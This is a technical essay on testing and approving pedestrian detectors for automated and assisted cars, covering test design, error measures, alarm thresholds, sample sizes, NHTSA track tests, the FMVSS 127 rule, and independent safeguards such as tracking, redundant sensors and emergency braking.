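| Cruise, first impact | Badly predicted | Reports commissioned by Cruise, and Koopman's reading of them | Possibly in part: the software kept losing her track |
| Cruise, dragging | Answered wrongly | The same reports | In part: her legs were in camera view but never tracked |
| Tesla, fatal crash of November 2023 | Sensors degraded without the system noticing | NHTSA, investigation still open in July 2026 | Unknown |
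| Waymo, San Francisco cyclist | Detected late because hidden | Waymo's account | No, if the account is complete |
| Waymo, Santa Monica child | Detected late because hidden, perhaps also answered wrongly | Waymo's account of the detection, and official descriptions of the scene | No, if the account is correct |

The public evidence does not show that a plain failure to detect a visible person was the main cause of any of the five events. Such a failure contributed to the dragging, may have contributed to the first Cruise impact, and could turn out to have been involved in the Tesla crash. Five events are far too few to estimate how common each type is, and they are not a random sample. Only the San Francisco collision involved a cyclist. Crashes in which the software never detected anyone may also be under-represented, because only the sensor recordings can prove that it didn't, and the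 company usually holds those.

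## Testing a detector before anyone relies on it

An assessor who has to approve a detector before it is used has test results but no crash record. Suppliers usually put a score at the top of a test report, but it means little until someone has decided what the detector must find, which groups of people to score separately, what counts as an error, which threshold to use and how many cases are enough. It is best to settle these questions in that order and before anyone sees results, because a supplier who chooses the measure afterwards can usually find one that makes the detector look good.

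### Stating the task and its limits

The claim that a detector "detects pedestrians" is too vague to test. A usable requirement might cover streets with a 50 km/h limit, by day and at night with dipped headlights, in dry weather and in rain. In those conditions, the detector would have to report every person taller than 50 centimetres who is in the road or about to enter it, early enough for the car to stop. This includes people who are sitting down or pushing a bicycle, unless the requirement excludes them and something else protects them.

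*Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, recommends finding a network's weak points and then restricting its use to conditions in which it performs well enough, for example to pedestrians within a certain range of heights. This works only for limits that the operator can enforce. An operator can take cars out of service in fog, but has no control over whether they encounter very short people or people who have fallen over.

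The words "early enough" have to become a distance. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, calculate one for a car on a slippery road. They add 2 metres of margin, 4 metres from the rear axle to the front of the car, 0.4 seconds of processing, and the braking distance with a friction coefficient of 0.3:

d = 2 + 4 + 0.4v + v²/(2 × 0.3 × 9.81)

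At 30 km/h (8.33 metres per second), this comes to 21 metres, or 22 with their rounding. At 50 km/h, the same formula gives 44 metres. A person appears half as tall in the image at 44 metres as at 22, so a good result at the shorter distance does not justify the higher speed.

### Choosing the slices

A slice is a defined subset of test cases, such as children at night, that testers score separately. Owner's manuals already contain a rough list of slices to test. Hsu's paper for the ESV vehicle-safety conference, *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, lists the stated limits of pedestrian warning in eleven cars of model year 2020. They include people under a metre tall, people in groups, people with umbrellas, luggage or wheelchairs, clothing that matches the background, and anyone not walking upright. One manual also mentions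 special clothing, which is a reason to test a road worker's reflective jacket at night, when headlights make the strips very bright while the rest of the body stays dark.

No test budget covers every combination, so someone has to decide where to look hardest. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, proposes to do this by risk. Engineers give each slice a weight, which rises with how serious a miss would be, how often the condition occurs and how much people are likely to over-trust the detector in it, and falls with how easy detection is. Each image then gets a score,

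r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₆z₆

where z is 1 if the image belongs to the slice and 0 if it does not. (The method also allows an extra term for signs of uncertainty, such as blur.) Testers examine the images with the highest scores. In the trial, a vehicle that might hide a pedestrian had a weight of 0.23, night 0.19, a small or distant pedestrian 0.15, glare 0.11, a dense crowd 0.08 and motion blur 0.05. A distant person in a crowd beside a parked van therefore scored 0.46, the highest score that occurred.

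Hüger tried this on 1,000 images from a public driving dataset, using the smallest version of a widely used detector and choosing 200 images with each method. A chosen image counted as a success if it belonged to a risk slice and contained at least one pedestrian the detector had missed. The success rate was 34.0% for random selection, 35.0% for a simple set of hand-written rules, and 98.5% for selection by risk.

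Most of that gain comes from the definition of success, which counts only images in a risk slice. Of the 1,000 images, 634 were in none, so a random selection would be expected to score at most about 37%, no matter how many people the detector missed. The detector was also extremely weak in this setting, missing 95.5% of the labelled pedestrians in the random sample, so finding its failures took no special method. Hüger states that the measure does not estimate general performance. A more useful trial would use a detector that rarely misses people and is good enough to be a candidate for approval.

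The test also used the detector's own output to tag images as containing crowds, small pedestrians or people near vehicles. If the detector found nobody in an image, the image could not enter any of these groups, however many people were there. This probably explains why it found 12.7% of pedestrians in the supposedly harder images and only 4.5% in the random ones. Testers can avoid the problem by using human labels, or a different and better detector, to sort the images.

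The most useful part of the proposal is its reporting rule, under which testers give the result for each slice and say whether the slice had enough cases to support it. Of the 1,000 images, 2 were taken at night and 3 had glare, and the selection by risk included none of the glare images. Hüger had given glare and blur lower weights partly because they were rare in this collection. This weighting is risky, since a condition can be rare in a dataset because nobody set out to record it.

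Public datasets have often lacked bad weather and details of lighting at night. Hsu reviewed eight pedestrian datasets published between 2010 and 2020. Three included rain and none mentioned snow or fog. Three included night scenes, but none recorded whether the headlights were on low or high beam. Suppliers now have much larger private collections, and an assessor can ask them which of these conditions their data include and record.

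### Children, skin tone and poor light

None of Hüger's six slices concerns who the pedestrian is. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four public datasets labelled by age, gender and skin tone, and found a significant bias against children. At night, detection also differed significantly between men and women, apparently to women's disadvantage. Detection was balanced overall between people with lighter and darker skin.

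The skin tone result conflicts with earlier research, cited in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, in which detectors missed people with darker skin more often. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* also cites a higher miss rate for children, which agrees with the age result. An assessor shouldn't assume that a skin tone gap exists or that it doesn't, and should ask for figures on the detector in question. Those figures need to separate day from night because, as the gender result shows, a difference that matters in the dark can be small in a total dominated by daytime images. Darkness also raises the miss rate for everyone, as Taylor and colleagues found when they kept a daytime threshold at night.

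Part of children's higher miss rate may come from their smaller size in the image. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* checks for such an effect by comparing groups of pedestrians whose bounding boxes have similar heights. The same kind of comparison between children and adults can help engineers choose a remedy. If children are missed as often as adults of similar height in the image, a sharper camera may help. If children are still missed more often, the training data are a more likely cause. But the decision on approval should use children's miss rate without any correction for size, because a car can hit a child it fails to detect whatever the cause.

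Small tests often fail to reveal a gap. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true miss rates of two groups. To have an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

people in each group. If the detector misses 10% of adults and 20% of children, n is 196. If it misses 5% and 6%, n is about 8,100. When children are one pedestrian in twenty, an ordinary dataset would need some 160,000 pedestrians to include that many. A supplier who reports "no significant difference" should therefore say how large a difference the test could have found.

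### Choosing the error measure

Researchers mostly score pedestrian detectors one image at a time, following a protocol described in *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015). A reported box counts as correct if its intersection over union with the true box is above 0.5. The miss rate is the share of labelled people without a matching box. It is reported with the average number of unmatched boxes, or false positives, per image.

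Both figures change with the threshold, so researchers usually combine them in the log-average miss rate. They find nine thresholds that give between 0.01 and 1 false positives per image, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, measure the miss rate m at each one, and take the geometric mean:

log-average miss rate = exp[(ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln m₉)/9]

The log-average miss rate is a single number, which is convenient for ranking research papers, but a car runs at only one threshold. Suppose we use three thresholds instead of nine. As the threshold falls, detector A misses 20%, 10% and 5% of people, and detector B misses 40%, 10% and 2.5%. Both have a log-average miss rate of 10%, but B misses twice as many people as A at the highest threshold and half as many at the lowest.

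The usual choice of test cases can also hide a detector's failure to find a person directly ahead. Researchers normally quote the score on a "reasonable" subset, which contains people at least 50 pixels tall whose visible part fills at least 65% of their full bounding box. Feifel and colleagues found that this rule can exclude someone right in front of the car, for example in a group crossing the road, so missing that person does not change the score.

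Distant pedestrians also outnumber nearby ones. Feifel and colleagues' test images contained 1,617 clearly visible pedestrians, of whom 348 were within the 22-metre braking distance and 1,269 were further away. If a detector missed ten more of the nearby pedestrians, the miss rate for that group would rise by 2.9 percentage points, but the combined rate would rise by only 0.6.

Feifel and colleagues therefore sorted the errors by how much they matter for safety. They used images in which labellers had outlined every person and object, not just drawn boxes around them. They classed each missed person as foreground or background if clearly visible, and otherwise by whether objects, other people or both hid them. They also separated false positives that were badly sized or placed boxes around real people from "ghosts", which had nothing to do with any person. This distinction matters because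 a car might well brake for a ghost, whereas a second box on a real pedestrian does little harm.

They then trained 44 detectors, eleven from each of four designs. Detectors of the same design differed only in the random values that training started from. The work first appeared at a workshop in 2022, so the designs are no longer new. The table gives each design's average log-average miss rate in per cent, and lower is better. The last two columns count only ghosts as false positives.

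| Design | Standard score | Background | Foreground |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6 | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5 | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1 | 5.6 | 1.6 |

One design, BGC-HRNet-w32, came first in every column, so the standard score has some value. But MDLA-UP-34 came second and FPN-ResNet-50 last on the standard score, while on nearby people FPN-ResNet-50 came second and MDLA-UP-34 last. A buyer choosing between those two by the standard score would have picked the one that more often misses people close to the car.

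The differences are small in absolute terms, since one percentage point of the 348 people in the foreground is between three and four people. The foreground category also does not distinguish people on the pavement from people in the lane, and it extends only to the braking distance for 30 km/h. For a car travelling at 50 km/h, many people in the background column would also be within braking distance.

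*Towards Safety Aware Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Systems* (2022) instead selects cases by time to collision, which is distance divided by closing speed. It picks out moments when the time to collision with a pedestrian is dangerously short and the camera detector has missed that pedestrian. Some of these misses remained after a tracker processed the detections. Two networks with similar scores on ordinary measures differed significantly in how many dangerous misses they produced.

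In an approval test, the best unit to count is the encounter rather than the image. An encounter begins when a person to whom the car may have to respond comes into view, and ends when the car has stopped or passed. The tester counts the encounter as a miss if the system has not reported the person by the last moment at which braking would prevent a collision. The system can therefore fail to detect the person for one frame without penalty, but not for so long that the car can no longer brake in time.

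### Setting the alarm threshold

Misses push the threshold down and false alarms push it up, so an assessor needs a limit for each. Suppose an operator will accept one false emergency, in which the car brakes hard for nobody, per 1,000 hours of driving. At 10 frames a second, that is one in

10 × 3,600 × 1,000 = 36 million frames

or about 3 per 100 million. This may sound excessively strict, but a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day would still have 100 false emergencies every day.

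The research paper *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* treats 0.1 false positives per image as a reasonable working condition for a real system. At 10 frames a second, that is one false positive every second.

Feifel and colleagues looked for the threshold at which each detector missed the fewest nearby pedestrians. Of the 44 detectors, 37 found all 348 pedestrians at some threshold. The other seven each missed one person even when they reported anything with a confidence above 0.01. At these thresholds, the detectors produced many false alarms. The design with the fewest produced 0.48 per image, which is nearly five a second, or about 17,000 an hour.

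Few of those false detections would make a car brake, because many lie outside its path and others disappear in the next frame or have no matching radar echo. Still, the filters between the detector and the brakes must remove all but about one in 17 million to stay within the limit of one false emergency per 1,000 hours. Every such filter, including Uber's one-second pause in Tempe, can also remove real people. A supplier must therefore measure misses after all the filtering, with the same settings that produced the false-alarm figure. A miss rate for the detector alone and a false-alarm rate for the finished car can both be correct, but together they don't describe any single system.

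In experiments by Feifel and colleagues, the best threshold varied greatly between training runs of the same design, so engineers have to set it for each trained detector and reset it after retraining. They also need to test the threshold on images that were not used to choose it, because a threshold chosen because it misses nobody in one set of images will usually miss somebody in the next.

When no threshold meets the limits on both misses and false alarms, the operator can lower the car's speed or add protection that does not depend on the detector. Quietly relaxing the limit on misses is tempting because false alarms annoy customers every week, while a miss may not show up for years.

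### How many cases are enough

A clean test record proves less than it seems to. Suppose the true chance of a miss is p in each encounter, and the encounters are independent. The chance of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the tester needs n large enough for a detector with miss rate p to have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05/ln(1 − p), or about 3/p

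By the rule of three, testers need about 30,000 encounters without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a detector's miss rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the detector misses once, they need about 47,000 encounters, and if it misses twice, about 63,000.

The rule also shows that a test on 348 pedestrians can establish little. Even a detector that found all of them might have a miss rate of 3/348, or nearly 1 in 100, and that figure is optimistic because the same images had been used to choose the threshold.

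The test is valid only if the encounters are independent. At ten frames a second, 30,000 frames is 50 minutes of video, which contains at most 300 people if they appear one at a time for ten seconds each. Driving past the same dummy on the same track 1,000 times doesn't give 1,000 independent encounters either. Testers need different people in different places and conditions, either in the proportions the car will encounter on the road or with the results weighted to match.

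A detector that meets the requirement will often fail a test of this size. If its true miss rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, its chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss is only e^(−1.5), or 22%. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true miss rate of about 1 in 285,000. A supplier whose detector is just inside the limit should plan a larger test that allows a few misses, and fix the permitted number in advance. Otherwise there will be pressure to dismiss the first miss as an unfair case, or to repeat the test until a run has no misses.

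The requirement also applies to each slice that someone wants to make a claim about. If one encounter in 1,000 involves a child at night, collecting 30,000 of them in ordinary driving would take about 30 million encounters. Staging them or searching recordings for them is far quicker, although staged cases tend to resemble one another. For many slices, no supplier will reach 30,000, so the data will support only a weaker claim. For example, 300 encounters with children at night without a miss show only that the miss rate is below 1 in 100.

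False alarms are much easier to test for than misses. By the same rule, showing fewer than one false emergency per 1,000 hours takes 3,000 hours of driving without one, which ten cars can complete in a couple of months. Nobody has to label the recordings either, because the car logs every hard braking and a reviewer can check whether anyone was there. Misses leave no such entry, so a development team will always know its false-alarm rate better than its miss rate, and it may put more effort into reducing false alarms.

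### Track tests of production cars

Track tests include the headlights, the tracker and the logic that decides when to act, all of which scores on recorded images leave out. Hsu reports tests that NHTSA supervised in 2020 on eleven cars of that model year from ten manufacturers. Each car approached an adult mannequin with swinging arms at 40 km/h. The mannequin either crossed the car's path, at 5 or 8 km/h, or stood or walked ahead of the car with its back turned. Testers recorded whether the forward collision warning sounded.

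Adding up the runs for all eleven cars clearly shows the effect of light. The night tests had no street lighting.

| Light | Runs | Runs with a warning | Cars that warned every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 190 | 174 (92%) | 6 |
| Night, high beam | 191 | 159 (83%) | 6 |
| Night, low beam | 152 | 102 (67%) | 3 |

Some cars' warnings varied greatly between types of run, which the totals do not show. In daylight, one car warned in all six runs in which the mannequin was ahead and facing away, but in none of the six in which it crossed. Another warned for all eleven crossings but only one of five mannequins ahead. A third warned for all ten crossings and in four of the eight other runs. The differences for these three cars were statistically significant under Fisher's exact test.

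At night on low beam, the same check flags only one car, but two others gave no warnings at all. One of them had warned in all 18 daytime runs but warned in none of 11 on low beam, and the other fell from 18 of 19 to none of 11. The check measures only consistency, by comparing the warning rate for crossing with the rate for not crossing, so it finds no difference when both are zero. An assessor who read only the verdict column would therefore have passed both cars.

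The owner's manual for the first car listed darkness among the system's limits. In Hsu's summary, the second car's manual mentioned short people, luggage and severe weather but not darkness. An owner would not have learned from it that the system might not respond to a pedestrian on an unlit road.

Timing was a further problem. Hsu gives the average warning times in terms of time to collision. For one car on low beam, these were 0.18 seconds when the mannequin crossed from the near side and 0.06 seconds when it ran from the far side. At 40 km/h, the car covers 2 metres in 0.18 seconds, so a driver could do nothing with such a warning, yet each one counts as a success in the totals. (Hsu reads longer times as slower detection. If they are times to collision, a longer time means an earlier warning, so the paper's remark that cars took longer to detect people who were not crossing may be the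 wrong way round.)

A missing warning does not prove that the detector missed the mannequin, because the warning logic may have suppressed the alert. The tests also used one adult figure and cars that are now several years old, and the samples were small. Even the car that warned in all 20 of its low-beam runs could have a failure rate as high as one in seven, at 95% confidence. Track tests of this size are good at exposing a serious weakness, such as a system that does not work on low beam, but establishing a low miss rate requires the large encounter count.

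### FMVSS 127

In preliminary tests, automatic emergency braking in model year 2025 vehicles did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light, according to NHTSA's press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (24 November 2026). The agency gave this as a reason for proposing to delay Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, the first American rule to set a minimum performance for such systems.

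*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) traces the history of the automatic braking rule that NHTSA issued in May 2024 for nearly all new cars and light trucks. These vehicles must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Their brakes must also come on automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. In November 2024, NHTSA granted parts of the carmakers' petitions for changes but left most of the rule as it was. The industry's trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February while the government reviews the rule.

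The proposal would move the deadline for large manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. It would also clarify the permitted variation in test speeds and add a way to check that a car detects faults in its braking system and alerts the driver. NHTSA is taking comments for 60 days after official publication, and the 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts the change.

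Much of the dispute is about false alarms. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, describes the Alliance's claim that the standard is practically impossible to meet with available technology and would make cars brake erratically. NHTSA has asked for data on false braking and its dangers. There is some evidence of this danger, at least in lorries. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected* describes an open federal investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle present, in some cases to a complete stop in a traffic lane. But a rate cannot be calculated from complaints without a count of hours driven, so they cannot show whether a system exceeds a limit such as one false emergency per 1,000 hours.

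*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group that calls the delay unnecessary. The group finds it odd that the same department is hurrying to approve automated vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking. NHTSA has estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year. If that is right, a two-year delay loses roughly two model years' worth of the benefit, less whatever carmakers would have achieved without the rule.

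The weak results in low light suggest that many cars would fail the standard today, as the industry argues, but also that carmakers have not solved the problem without a binding requirement. A longer deadline would be easier to defend if NHTSA published the test results by model, including both misses and false braking, so that buyers could meanwhile avoid the systems that fail at night. The government's five-star rating programme was due to cover pedestrian braking from model year 2026, but NHTSA (2025) postponed that by a year. Nearly all new light vehicles in the United States already have automatic emergency braking, but until the standard takes effect, no federal safety standard specifies how well it must work for a pedestrian in the dark.

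## Putting independent protection around the detector

No practical test can show that a detector never misses anyone, so the rest of the car has to stop a miss from turning into a collision. Engineers can keep an object's track when its label changes, detect obstacles without labelling them, add a second type of sensor, fit separate emergency braking, check whether the sensors still have a clear view, and slow the car when detections are uncertain. Each measure catches only some misses and has a drawback, usually more false alarms. Assessors will find it hardest to judge whether a measure would fail at the same time as the detector.

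### Tracks that survive relabelling

A tracker can match a new detection to an existing track by position, regardless of its label. If detections along one line are labelled "bicycle", "other" and "bicycle" in successive frames, the software then treats them as one moving object with a known speed. This method handles changing labels and short dropouts, and Uber adopted it after the Tempe crash.

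In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated cars that lack this memory. They inserted errors like those hostile interference could cause into a lidar detector's output, then passed the result to two simple rule-based controllers, one that kept a following distance and one that braked in emergencies. Without inserted errors, the car never hit the vehicle it was following on a highway. When that vehicle disappeared from the detector's output for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The controller treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared and braked an average of 0.6 seconds late, enough time for a car at 100 km/h to travel 17 metres.

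The percentages are only illustrative, because the simulation tested losses of vehicles, not pedestrians, and two of its figures are hard to reconcile. The emergency brake was set to act below a time to collision of 1.2 seconds, and it acted in 6.1% of the runs without inserted errors, yet the shortest time to collision reported for those runs is 1.6 seconds. The mechanism is still credible, because Uber's software lost Herzberg's history in much the same way.

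Keeping a track alive through a gap has its own cost, since the person may have stopped or turned back. If a pedestrian can change speed by 2 metres per second in each second, her position becomes uncertain by

½ × 2 × t² = t² metres

after t seconds without a detection. That is 25 centimetres after half a second but 4 metres after two seconds, by which time the car may be braking for an empty patch of road. A tracker can also swap two people who pass close together, and give a waiting pedestrian the speed of a cyclist. And it can do nothing for someone whom the detector has never found.

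### Obstacle detection without labels

Software can look for occupied space rather than people. It removes the lidar points that belong to the road surface, groups the rest into solid objects, and compares successive scans to find which ones are moving. This detects the man behind the cardboard box, and also the cyclist labelled as a post, provided the planner responds to her measured movement and not to the label.

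The false alarms come from harmless things that reflect light, such as steam from a drain, spray from a lorry or a drifting plastic bag. Ganiuly and colleagues also inserted phantom obstacles, which set off emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs. Nearly three quarters of the phantoms that triggered braking lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames cut false emergency braking by 63.7%, but Ganiuly and colleagues do not report how much this delayed braking for real obstacles.

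Low objects are the main weakness. Suppose a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically. At 60 metres the gap between them is 21 centimetres, so about eight beams hit a standing adult, but only one or two hit a person lying in the road at a height of 25 centimetres. A filter that removes road debris by discarding objects hit by fewer than three beams would also discard that person.

Label-free detection also provides little information about what an object will do next. A planner can assume that an unidentified object will continue its current motion, which would have been almost exactly right for Herzberg, but it cannot distinguish a child at the kerb from a litter bin. Label-free detection therefore works best alongside a learned detector, as a reason to slow down for objects that the learned detector has not identified.

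### Two channels and their shared causes

Adding a second type of sensor, such as radar or lidar beside a camera, mainly protects against conditions that blind one sensor and leave the other working. The safety argument for it usually begins with a multiplication. If each channel misses 1 in 1,000 encounters and the misses are independent, both miss in

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or 1 encounter in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both. Let p be the miss rate of each channel and β the shared portion. Then

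P(both miss) = βp + [(1 − β)p]² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009

which is about 1 in 20,000. A small overlap has made the pair fifty times worse than the multiplication suggested, and the shared part accounts for 98% of the joint misses. A third channel with the same weakness would barely change the result, whereas halving β would nearly halve it.

Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook because many lie outside the sensors. Both channels may use the same clock, processor or power supply. If a clock error puts the camera and lidar 50 milliseconds apart, their pictures of the road differ by 0.7 metres at 50 km/h, and the software may fail to match them. Two detectors trained on the same labelled scenes can share a blind spot for people sitting on the ground. Heavy rain can weaken both a camera and a lidar, and no sensor on the car can see a child completely hidden behind a van.

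The rule for combining the channels matters as much as their number. The table assumes that each channel also causes one false emergency per 1,000 hours, and that 5% of misses and 5% of false alarms affect every channel at once.

| The car brakes when | Missed encounters | False emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| A single channel reports a person | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 hours |
| Either of two channels does | 1 in 20,000 | 2 per 1,000 hours |
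| Both of two channels do | 1 in 500 | 1 per 20,000 hours |
| At least two of three channels do | 1 in 19,000 | 1 per 20,000 hours |

A supplier who describes a car as having "redundant sensing" may mean any of the last three rows. In the third, adding the second sensor has doubled the number of misses. Many systems fall outside the table because they feed all the sensors into one network, which produces a single list of objects and is therefore one channel, however accurate it may be.

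Testers can measure β by taking the encounters that one channel missed and counting how many the other missed as well. If the camera channel missed 1,000 and the radar channel missed 50 of those, β is about 5%. Using the radar to find the camera's misses is the cheapest method, but it leaves out anyone whom both channels missed. Testers instead need people to label the recordings, or a reference sensor on the test car that neither channel uses. They also need a large number of misses, because even if the radar caught all of 100 camera misses, β could still be as high as 3%.

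### Cameras alone or several types of sensor

Tesla's cars drive with cameras only, while Waymo and most other developers of driverless cars combine cameras with radar and lidar. Elon Musk has defended Tesla's choice by arguing that conflicting sensor readings create a new problem, because the software has to choose between them. Supporters add that people drive by sight and that road signs, signals and brake lights are designed to be seen. Cameras are also cheap enough to fit to every car, so a manufacturer can collect far more examples of rare events.

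ISO (2022) supports the point about disagreement by listing weak rules for combining sensors among the ways a fault-free system can behave dangerously. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues note in *The ML FMEA* that the same problem exists in aircraft, where two altimeters that give different readings can make an autopilot misbehave. Uber's method of ranking its sensors may have contributed to the changing labels in Tempe. In the Cruise dragging, the software got the woman's position wrong even though a side camera had her legs in view.

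The fact that people drive by sight is a weaker argument for camera-only cars than it seems. Nearly three quarters of American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, so sight alone is not a high standard at night. Careful drivers also slow down in fog because they know they cannot see. A camera-only car must also recognise when it cannot see, and NHTSA is now investigating whether Tesla's system can do this.

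The two sides differ over the value of β in the common-cause sum, which is the share of misses that have a common cause. Eight cameras give eight views, but in thick fog nearly all their misses share a cause, so β is close to 1. Between a camera and a radar, β should be much lower, because fog hardly affects radar. It is unclear how much lower it is for pedestrians, since radar resolves little detail at long range and its software may filter out slow-moving objects. To find out, testers would need to run the same car through the same encounters with and without the second sensor, and count misses and false braking each time.

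Until someone publishes such a test, the case for several types of sensor is stronger for a car without a driver. Its supplier has to cover darkness, glare and fog, and the most direct way is to add a sensor that works on a different physical principle. A camera-only driver assistance system is easier to defend if it warns the driver in time when the view deteriorates. In either case, the assessor should look at joint misses in bad conditions rather than the number of sensors.

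### Separate emergency braking

Emergency braking can catch errors that no extra sensor would, because it can act when the detector works but the planner selects the wrong action. It needs its own way of detecting people and its own access to the brakes. The Volvo in Tempe had a factory system with both, but Uber had switched it off.

In the simulation by Ganiuly and colleagues, the emergency brake and the cruise control used the same lidar detector and tracker, so when the vehicle ahead disappeared from that shared input, both controllers lost it. This design has only one layer of protection against a missed detection, although it appears to have two on a block diagram. An assessor can check for this dependence by asking the supplier to delete a pedestrian from the main detector's output during a track test and seeing whether the car still brakes.

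Designers keep false alarms down by letting the emergency brake act only at the last moment, and this limits what it can do. Take a threshold of 1.2 seconds. A car at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) is then 16.7 metres from the pedestrian. It covers 4.2 metres before the brakes bite, which leaves 12.5 metres, and at a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared it arrives at

√(13.9² − 2 × 7 × 12.5) = 4.3 metres per second

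or about 15 km/h. This is far better than 50, but it is still a collision. An earlier threshold would avoid the impact and would also brake for more people who were about to stop at the kerb.

A separate emergency braking system can command a stop when the planner commands a swerve, so engineers have to decide in advance which command takes priority. The braking system may also work in a narrower range of conditions than the car it protects. In NHTSA's track tests, for example, some production systems gave no warning when the car's headlights were on low beam.

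### When detection and driving both fail

In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) modelled how missed hazards and bad driving decisions combine. The simulated car moves between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection, whether it is going faster than 15 metres per second, and whether a hazard requires it to brake. They used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often cars change state. The software may detect a hazard at once, detect it late, or detect it but fail to respond properly. They call the part that decides how to respond, including any safety monitor, the "driving policy".

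Popov and colleagues then calculated the chance of an accident in 9,100 hours, about a year of nonstop driving. With a perfect driving policy and a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing each hazard, the chance of a serious accident was 0.1% and of a minor one 0.12%. With perfect detection and a driving policy that failed at a rate of 10⁻⁵, apparently per hour spent in a hazard, the chance of a serious accident was 1.2% and of a minor one just over 2%. They call this a difference of two orders of magnitude, but the second pair of figures is only about 12 to 17 times the first.

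The model does not show that detection matters less than driving decisions, because the failure rates are assumptions and the rates for the two kinds of failure are in different units. The model also makes overlooked hazards almost harmless. It counts any braking harder than 2 metres per second squared as a hazard, so hazards are common. If there were only ten an hour, the car would meet 91,000 of them and overlook 91, yet its chance of any accident is about 1 in 450. That means only one overlooked hazard in about 41,000 would lead to a crash. This may be realistic for the conflicts the model covers, in which a car ahead brakes briefly and speeds up again, but not for a pedestrian who has stepped into the lane.

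Another set of runs combined both kinds of failure. The results fell into two groups, and Popov and colleagues attribute the split to the reliability of the driving policy. But these runs allowed no accident before a late detection, so a miss could not cause a crash by itself. The group with the worse driving policy also had worse detection, so the comparison does not fully separate their effects.

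The model is more useful for showing the value of layered protection. In a version where the driving policy could fail only after a late detection, the chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours was around 0.01%, even at the highest failure rate tested, because both failures had to involve the same hazard. Designers can use this kind of model early on to decide how reliable each part must be, as long as the inputs account for shared causes, such as a dark wet road that both delays detection and lengthens braking.

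### Degraded sensors and a safe response

Degradation detection has to recognise when mud, fog, glare or misalignment has impaired a car's camera, and do so before the car meets a pedestrian. Tesla's record shows that this detection can miss common conditions. False alarms are also a problem, because drivers will soon ignore a warning that comes on whenever the sun is low, and a driverless taxi that stops for every shower is of little use.

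Abbaspour and colleagues give sample requirements for a learned component that checks whether a car is on a road where it is allowed to drive itself. The component must test the camera's alignment and the accuracy of the car's satellite position every ten minutes. If a sensor gives no valid data for 200 milliseconds, the component must rely more on the other sensors. If its overall confidence then stays below 0.75 for 100 milliseconds, the car must reduce its maximum speed and alert the driver. If confidence is below 0.80 in a separate check, the component must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds.

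These requirements are more testable than a promise to "handle sensor failure", but each number needs checking against real driving conditions. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 8 kilometres in ten minutes, so a camera knocked sideways by a branch could stay misaligned for most of a trip. The confidence limits mean little unless the score is calibrated in bad weather. Another requirement is at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, a system makes 180,000 in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. The second half is therefore 1,800 times stricter than the first, unless the two halves count errors differently.

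A more direct check is to measure how far the car can see. If the map shows a signpost ahead and the detector normally finds such posts at 80 metres but today finds them at 20, visibility is poor, whatever the cause. The car can then choose a speed v at which it can stop within the range R where it still finds people reliably:

vδ + v²/2a ≤ R

With a delay δ of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration a of 7 metres per second squared, a range R of 20 metres permits a speed of about 53 km/h, 10 metres permits about 36 km/h, and 5 metres permits about 23 km/h. These speeds would be lower on a wet road. A signpost is easier to detect than a person in a dark coat, so the operator has to set R from tests with people.

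Slowing down is the most general response to uncertainty because it helps with a hidden child, a late detection or a weak brake. In a simulation by Ganiuly and colleagues, reducing speed whenever detections became unstable cut highway collisions after the detector lost a vehicle from 27.3% to 9.4% of runs, but made trips take 6.8% longer. All their safeguards together cut collisions across all scenarios by 68.9%, though longer detection dropouts remained especially hard to handle.

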